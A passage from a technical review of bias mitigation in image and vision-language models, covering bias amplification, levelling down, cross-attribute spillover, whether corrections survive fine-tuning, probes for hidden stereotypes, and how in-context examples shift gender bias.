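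They then balanced COCO by repeating pictures until women made up between 47.5% and 52.5% of the people shown with each of 52 objects. After training a ResNet50, they compared these shares in its predictions with those in the training data. The average difference was 5.5 points for single objects and 21.9 when they included combinations of objects. On imSitu, the figures were 1.3 and 9.4. In CelebA, where the groups were hair colours, the difference was larger for single attributes (27.4) than when they included combinations (23.1).

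Zhao and colleagues call these differences bias amplification, but their measure ignores the direction of the differences. The signed average for COCO with combinations was −16.3, so the predictions mostly linked combinations to the over-represented gender less strongly than the training data did. Chance probably contributes to the differences too, because the measure includes very rare combinations. If a combination appears in only two test pictures, the share of women can only be 0, 50 or 100%. If the true share is 50%, chance alone produces an average difference of 25 points.

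A comparison of existing corrections, this time without balancing the data first, gave mixed results. Lower scores are better.

| Correction | COCO, with combinations | imSitu, with combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 37.5 |
| Oversampling | 14.0 | 35.8 |
| Adversarial training | 17.1 | 38.7 |
| Data repair (subsampling) | 17.2 | 16.2 |

Data repair worsened the score on COCO but more than halved it on imSitu. Balancing single attributes clearly fails to control combinations of attributes, but these results do not show that it usually makes them worse.

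This study covers combinations of objects, activities and places. *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups* (Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2020) covers combinations of social groups and analyses quotas in ranked lists. In one example, which uses the hourly pay of 5,779 employees of the city of Chicago, a quota that gives women a proportional share of the best-paid positions leaves fewer for men. Men who work part-time were already under-represented in those positions and become even more so.

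The same arithmetic applies to an image search that aims for equal numbers of men and women. To put more men on the first page for "nurse", the system has to remove some women. If the results already included few Black women or older women, they could include even fewer afterward, despite having equal numbers of men and women. Training a model to produce equal gender shares could have the same effect, unless the target also covers combinations of gender with attributes such as race and age.

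### When a gap closes because accuracy falls

A classifier that recognises 90% of female nurses and 36% of male nurses could close the gap by recognising only 36% of each. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that many methods for making image classifiers fairer do something similar.

The table compares methods on CelebA, with results averaged over 13 attributes such as eyeglasses and bangs. The gap is the difference between men and women in how often the model recognises an attribute that is present. The methods come from three sets of experiments, so each set needs its own baseline.

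| Method | Gap, points | Recognised, better-served group | Recognised, worse-served group | Accuracy, worse-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | 12.5 | 73.9% | 61.3% | 90.1% |
| Penalty on the gap | 3.8 | 56.1% | 52.3% | 87.9% |
| Baseline B | 8.0 | 80.9% | 72.9% | 91.4% |
| FairMixup | 3.6 | 47.9% | 44.3% | 86.4% |
| Baseline C | 15.2 | 72.3% | 57.1% | 89.5% |
| Reweighting | 7.7 | 67.4% | 59.7% | 89.1% |
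| Separate outputs for men and women | 9.6 | 75.6% | 66.1% | 88.9% |

Penalising the gap between the two groups reduced it by more than two thirds, but the model recognised the attributes less often in both groups. FairMixup, which trains on blends of pictures from the two groups, lowered recognition by 33 points in one group and 29 in the other. Reporting only the gap and overall accuracy could hide much of this loss. With the penalty, for example, overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 91.1%, because most people lack most of the attributes and a model that misses them is still usually right.

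Levelling down can be avoided. Reweighting raised recognition in the worse-served group, and separate outputs raised it in both groups. But accuracy in the worse-served group still fell by about half a point with each method, presumably because the models also gave the labels to more people who lacked the attributes. Zietlow and colleagues prefer to measure accuracy because a model could achieve perfect recognition by giving every label to everyone.

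They trace levelling down to the capacity of modern networks. A large network can fit its training pictures almost perfectly, so its errors there are near zero for both groups. The gap appears only on new pictures:

gap ≈ |extra error on new pictures, group A − extra error on new pictures, group B|

A penalty calculated on the training pictures barely reflects this gap. It can still shrink the gap by making the model worse, because a model that answers at random treats both groups equally. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) adds that this levelling down is often the mathematically optimal solution when a developer demands equality and otherwise maximises accuracy. A better training algorithm would not fix the problem in that case, because the problem comes from the goal itself.

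Zietlow and colleagues generate more varied pictures for the group on which the model is least accurate. Their method, g-SMOTE, uses an image generator's internal representation to blend a face with several similar faces that share the attribute. An adaptive version measures each group's accuracy on held-out pictures during training and creates more examples for the group with the lowest accuracy.

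With only men and women as groups, worst-group accuracy rose only slightly, from 90.1% to 90.4%, and the recognition gap grew from 12.5 to 14.3 points. The method did much better when the researchers used 160,000 training pictures and defined four groups by gender and whether the attribute was present. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the gap fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, while average accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

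A widening gap can be equally misleading, as with FairerCLIP, where it came mainly from gains for the better-served group.

### Gender and race in assistants

*Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* by Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) uses "seesaw" to describe fluctuations between an assistant's layers and between the signals that each layer combines. Despite what the title suggests, the word does not mean that an assistant can improve on gender only by getting worse on race.

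Lan and colleagues asked assistants questions such as which gender is more likely to do a better job in a given occupation. They showed a picture of a man, a picture of a woman, both or neither, and told the assistant to treat pictures as a reference only. The fairness score is the share of answers such as "both" or "equal". When the researchers took answers from each of the last ten layers, the score fluctuated, peaking before the final layer and then dropping. The model normally answers only from its final layer, so some of this fluctuation may come from reading its answer too early.

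They then compared three corrections: LoRA fine-tuning, preference training with an added penalty on uneven probabilities, and a projection that needs no training. The projection removes an average "biased" direction from the assistant's internal representations and strengthens a "fair" one. The table shows fairness scores for race and gender on one of the two test sets.

| Assistant | Original, race / gender | LoRA | Preference training | Projection |
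|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.68 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.84 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.86 |

The projection improved both scores in all four assistants. LoRA raised the gender score but lowered the race score in the two Qwen models, which is the only sign of a trade-off. The drops amount to about four or five of the 176 race questions, and they did not recur on the other test set. The training examples appear to have covered gender and race together, so the experiment could not show how correcting for gender alone affects race.

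Another weakness of the score is that an assistant could get full marks by answering "both" to everything. At some settings, the projection produced answers such as "Fair fair." At the standard setting, accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed (80.1% to 80.0% for the largest model).

The rise in gender bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B after fine-tuning does not show whether bias moves between attributes, because the training targeted gender itself.

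In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) ran the missing test on ten text-only language models. They corrected the models for one kind of bias at a time and measured bias about gender, race, religion and profession after each correction. Their benchmark, StereoSet, offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a sentence. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns the stereotypical one a higher probability, so 50 is ideal.

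The corrections sometimes reduced the targeted bias, but they often increased other biases or made the models less coherent. Sometimes they also reduced biases they had not targeted. Two of the four methods were projections and a third was a written instruction, so only the fourth, which edits the model's weights, resembles fine-tuning. The estimates for religion are imprecise because they rest on 78 examples, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points.

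Vision-language assistants contain language models, so these results make spillovers plausible in them too. The results do not show whether a particular correction will help or harm another group.

### What an evaluation has to include

To detect displaced bias, a developer has to test attributes that the correction did not target, starting with those most strongly correlated with the corrected attribute. For a nurse classifier corrected for gender, these might include age, race, clothing and setting. The developer should also report the direction of every change.

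The evaluation also needs to cover combinations of attributes. Two genders, seven racial groups and two age groups make 28 combinations. With 50 nurses in each and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points per combination. Narrowing it to five points would take about 250 nurses per combination, or 7,000 in total. Measuring false positives would take a similar number of people in other jobs. Testing the original and corrected models on the same pictures makes the comparison more precise.

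With so many comparisons, some groups will seem to get worse by chance. If the developer tests all 28 combinations at the usual 5% level, one or two will show a significant change on average, even if the correction did nothing. Testing only the most important combinations, chosen in advance, reduces this problem. Retraining the model several times without the correction would also show how much the results vary by chance.

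The evaluation should report each group's accuracy and error rates before and after the correction, as well as the gap between groups. Worst-group accuracy alone is not enough, because in the hospital ward example it improved while the classifier stopped recognising male nurses in wards.

Even a thorough evaluation covers only the attributes that someone has thought to label or edit. Alavi shows that two causal models can fit the same training data and still make different predictions for every group in which a cue is misleading. A developer therefore also needs pictures that differ in only one cue, such as the same nurse in a ward and in an office.

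## Whether the correction lasts or only hides the association

A correction can pass all of the developer's tests and still fail once other people use the model. It can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test. A company might apply the model to a task that nobody tested, or fine-tune it on pictures in which nearly all the nurses are women. The model may also still link nurses with women internally, although its answers no longer show it.

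Earlier sections showed that corrections often carry over only partly to new concepts, and a good score on one collection of pictures is weak evidence of a good score on another. Ramos and colleagues ranked 29 uncorrected CLIP models by gender bias on a whole dataset and on five groups of similar pictures within it. The whole-dataset ranking agreed moderately with the ranking on watermarked pictures (a rank correlation of 0.59). Its correlations with the rankings on pictures of sports, music, walking and guitars lay between −0.12 and 0.29, and none was significant.

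A new classifier can also do worse on corrected embeddings than on the original ones. This happened with PRISM and two related corrections in Mertia and colleagues' UrbanCars experiments.

### Further pretraining on gender-neutral captions

*Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a correction made before fine-tuning still helps afterwards. The researchers pretrained five versions of three models (LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP) for one more pass through a set of captioned pictures, replacing gendered words so that "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog". They gradually raised the share of neutral captions from 15% to 100% because they feared that a sudden switch would make the models forget what they had learned.

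They then fine-tuned the original and the neutral models on the same tasks, without further correction. The tasks were answering questions about pictures, judging whether a sentence describes a pair of pictures, and matching pictures with captions.

This training set contains no counter-examples. It keeps a picture of a female nurse and changes only the caption. The method therefore teaches a model to mention gender less often, but doesn't teach it that men can be nurses. When the researchers hid the gendered words in captions and had one LXMERT model fill them in, it predicted a neutral word about 37% of the time, up from about 20%. They also compared the links between gender and objects in the models' predictions with those in the data. LXMERT's score moved close to zero, but zero on this measure means that the predictions are as skewed as the data.

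After fine-tuning, most of the neutral models had smaller accuracy gaps between examples about men, women and people of unstated gender, both on a set of questions called VQAv2 and in matching pictures with captions. In one LXMERT model, the gap between the best and worst group on VQAv2 shrank by 4.5 points. But the link between gender and the models' answers did not change consistently. On GQA, another set of questions, it weakened in a version of ALBEF and strengthened in BLIP.

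Cabello and colleagues also searched for pictures using captions that mention no gender. Every model returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women, whether or not it had trained on neutral captions. Most of that imbalance probably comes from the collection, which had 345 pictures of men and 207 of women.

The evidence for smaller accuracy gaps is fairly weak. Most results come from a single training run, and the paper contradicts itself about LXMERT. It lists VQAv2 among the tasks where the model's gaps grew slightly, then reports the 4.5-point reduction on that task. The paper concludes that the method does not reduce performance, but the other LXMERT model found the right picture for a caption in 50.2% of searches, down from 54.4%. ALBEF and BLIP also lost some accuracy at judging sentences about pairs of pictures.

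### What language models suggest about later fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this more directly on RoBERTa, a text-only model. They corrected the model while training it on one task, discarded its final layer, and fine-tuned the rest on new data without correction.

One of the biases concerned hate speech. Classifiers often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because the word "Muslim" appears in many hateful posts. To correct this, the researchers removed such words and penalised large changes in the prediction. The table shows how much false positive rates differed between sentences about different groups, where lower is better. The posts came from the websites Gab and Stormfront.

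| Training | Gab, then other Gab posts | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final task only, no correction | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both tasks, no correction | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both tasks, correction in the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final task only, with correction | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

When both rounds used posts from Gab, much of the correction remained. When the second round used another website, most of the improvement came from the extra training, and the correction added less than two points, within the variation between runs. Correcting the model during the final task worked best in all three cases.

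Results for other biases were mixed. Classifiers often wrongly flag tweets in African American English, and the earlier correction helped with this although correcting the final task directly did not. When the task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, the corrected model showed less gender stereotyping than one with the same earlier training and no correction, but no less than a model that had skipped the earlier training. Correcting several biases at once worked for some combinations of datasets but not others.

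Jin and colleagues suggest why a correction can survive further training. In the corrected model, words such as "Muslim" had little influence on the prediction, and the gradient of that influence was also small, so the first steps of new training hardly changed it. Freezing the corrected layers to preserve the correction reduced the bias when a model corrected on Stormfront data was then trained on Gab data, but increased it in the other direction, and made the classifier less accurate in both.

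A correction confined to the final layer has no such protection. If a hospital replaces the refitted layer of the earlier nurse classifier with one fitted to data as skewed as the original, the weight for gender returns from 0 to 2.94, which completely undoes the correction.

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that fine-tunes a corrected vision model on new data and then measures its bias again. The closest test, by Ramos and colleagues, compares assistants built on ten different CLIP models. If corrected encoders behave like those ten, correcting one would do little to reduce bias in an assistant built on it. But the ten models differed in bias because of their original training, and none had been corrected.

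### What a probe can recover

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute for each input. The researcher freezes the model, records its activations for labelled examples, trains the probe to predict each example's label from those activations, and tests it on new examples. If the probe does much better than guessing, the activations contain information about the label, even if the model's answers never reveal it.

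Concern about hidden stereotypes goes back to *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which examined word embeddings corrected by two methods. One was projection. The other, GN-GloVe, trains new embeddings and pushes gender information into a single number, which users can then leave out. Both methods had greatly reduced the bias by the usual measure, which is a word's position along the direction from "she" to "he".

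The researchers excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". From the rest, they took the 2,500 words that had leaned most towards men before the correction and the 2,500 that had leaned most towards women. They trained a probe on 1,000 of these words and tested whether it could predict which way each of the other 4,000 had leaned.

| Embeddings | Probe accuracy, uncorrected | Probe accuracy, corrected |
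|---|---|---|
| Projection | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| GN-GloVe | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Even without labels, an algorithm that sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters reproduced the old division with 92.5% accuracy after projection and 85.6% with GN-GloVe, compared with 50% for guessing.

The association remains because stereotyped words also resemble one another. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have embeddings of length 1, a similarity of 0.60 and a gender part of 0.2 each. The gender parts contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the similarity. Removing them leaves 0.56, and rescaling the embeddings to length 1 raises it to 0.56/0.96 ≈ 0.58. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A hiring program that learned to reject receptionists could therefore reject nurses too.

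These accuracies probably overstate how much stereotype remained, because the test used the words with the strongest lean, which are the easiest to classify. The words treated as neutral also included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", whose link with women is part of their meaning. But such words can hardly make up most of the 5,000, and Gonen and Goldberg found the same pattern for professions alone. The more a profession had leaned towards men before the correction, the more male-leaning neighbours it had afterwards (a correlation of 0.61 for projection and 0.79 for GN-GloVe).

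### Recognising gender without the stereotype

Gonen and Goldberg's probe recovered stereotypical gender associations in words that should have none. A probe that recovers the gender of a person in a photograph tests something else. A model needs to recognise women to find images of "a woman repairing a bicycle" or to tell a blind user who is in a picture. A probe on the refitted nurse classifier's features would easily identify gender, even though the classifier's decision about who is a nurse no longer depends on it.

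A probe can detect gender in a model's features even if the correction has worked. To test for the stereotype, a researcher can train a probe on pictures of people whose gender is visible, then apply it to pictures of workers whose gender is hidden, with no clues such as long hair. If the probe tends to predict "woman" for nurses and "man" for surgeons, the features encode a gender that the picture doesn't show. Even if a linear probe finds no such pattern, a more flexible one might.

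Some methods try to remove the sensitive attribute itself. *FairNVT* (2026) adds two small branches to a frozen encoder, one for the task and one for the sensitive attribute, and disrupts the second with random noise. It reports fairer predictions and embeddings from which the attribute is harder to predict. Removing gender suits a classifier whose one fixed task never needs it, but would damage a general model that has to find pictures of women.

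Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether stereotypes can be removed from the text-only model Gemma-2-9B without impairing recognition. They asked it to assign a gender or race to first names, where the association is real, and to professions, where it is a stereotype. They then used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most influenced its answers about names, and switched them off.

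For gender, the skew in the answers about professions fell by 6.1%, while accuracy on names rose by 0.8%. For race, the skew fell by 34.2% and accuracy on names fell by 2.1%. Recognition and stereotype are therefore at least partly separable in this model. But the gain for gender was small, and most professions did not change. For race, the answers became more skewed for some professions, such as janitor and carpenter. The same approach made the model's answers about the education each profession requires 75.5% more skewed, because it began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms for stereotypes and recognition are independent, but they also describe racial bias as deeply entangled with recognition, which fits their results better.

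### Neutral answers and gendered representations

A vision-language assistant can give neutral answers while its internal representations lean towards one gender. The assistants that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested on workers with hidden faces mostly left gender out of their descriptions but guessed "male" when pressed. The researchers also measured which gender the pictures evoked inside each model, layer by layer:

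1. Take the activations for one patch of the picture and convert them into the same space as the model's text embeddings.
2. Find the 20 closest words in a balanced list of gendered words such as "wife" and "uncle".
3. Count each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and take the average.
4. Average the scores of the 5% of patches with the strongest lean.

Pictures without people scored close to zero. On the ambiguous pictures, the score correlated moderately (0.52) with the output of a conventional probe trained on examples with visible gender.

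For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male throughout the network, and the assistants answered "male". For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the score leaned female in the middle layers and then fell sharply, and the assistants still mostly answered "male". The assistants never answered "female" when the score leaned male inside the network. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed a milder decline, so instruction training did not create it.

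To test whether the model's internal gender association affects its answers, the researchers removed a gender direction from the picture's activations at one middle layer of Qwen2-VL. The share of nurses the model called female fell from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers fell from 60% to 40%. In a second experiment, adding a female direction raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. Each occupation had only 20 or 30 pictures, but the contrast with the random change is strong evidence that the model uses this gender information.

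Removing the direction made the answers more male rather than more balanced. Even for pilots, the share of "female" answers fell from 45% to 30%. The assistant apparently tends to answer "male" when it has no female signal, so a developer who erased gender from the activations could strengthen that tendency.

The study shows that neutral descriptions are poor evidence that a stereotype is gone. It does not show that training on counter-examples merely hides stereotypes, because none of these assistants had undergone such training. A developer should at least repeat the test with a forced choice, which requires no access to the model's internals. Probing matters most when other software uses the embeddings directly, because a neutral answer offers no protection there. In a preliminary test, 70 to 80% of the nearest neighbours of the ambiguous pictures of florists and preschool teachers were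 pictures of women. However, the pictures of women mostly showed indoor service work and those of men mostly showed outdoor work, so the match may reflect the scene rather than gender.

An internal lean also may not always be a fault. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female lean. Pink clothing is weak but real evidence of the wearer's gender, so a model that ignored it would be less accurate. The lean becomes a stereotype when the model treats such a clue as conclusive, or when the clue affects its answer about something else, such as the person's job.

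### Examples that tip a balanced model

An assistant's balance can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Users often include a few worked examples, such as pictures with captions, to show the assistant what they want. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* tested how the gender of the people in these examples affects six assistants. The bias score is the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, so a negative score means a higher error rate for women. A caption counts as an error if it names the wrong gender and as correct if it names none.

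Phi-3.5-vision was almost perfectly balanced when it wrote captions without examples, with a score of −0.09 percentage points. Eight examples showing only men moved the score to −1.88, and eight showing only women moved it to +2.14. With eight gender-balanced examples, the score was −0.75. The test set had 1,065 pictures of each gender, so a gap of two points is about 21 pictures.

The effect was much larger when the assistants had to choose between "his" and "her" for a worker in a picture. MiniCPM-o 2.6 went from −27.5 without examples to +27.2 with eight examples of women. But when three of the assistants answered general questions about pictures, the examples barely changed the gap between men and women. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* concludes that the examples matter only when the answer contains gendered words.

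The prompt introduced the bias behind these shifts, because the same model moved in either direction depending on the examples. The shifts therefore do not reveal a stereotype already in the model, and a model with no stereotypes might also copy a pattern repeated eight times in its prompt. The errors also concern the gender of people whose gender is visible, not who can be a nurse. The experiment shows that a balanced score applies to a model together with the prompt used to test it, so a developer who measures a corrected assistant without examples has not tested how it behaves with them.

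The imbalance can arise unintentionally, because some systems automatically pick the examples most similar to the new picture. When the examples came from a collection with twice as many men as women, Phi-3.5-vision's score fell to about −2.3, slightly worse than with examples of men only. Balancing the collection removed only part of the bias, because the most similar pictures can still be mostly of one gender.
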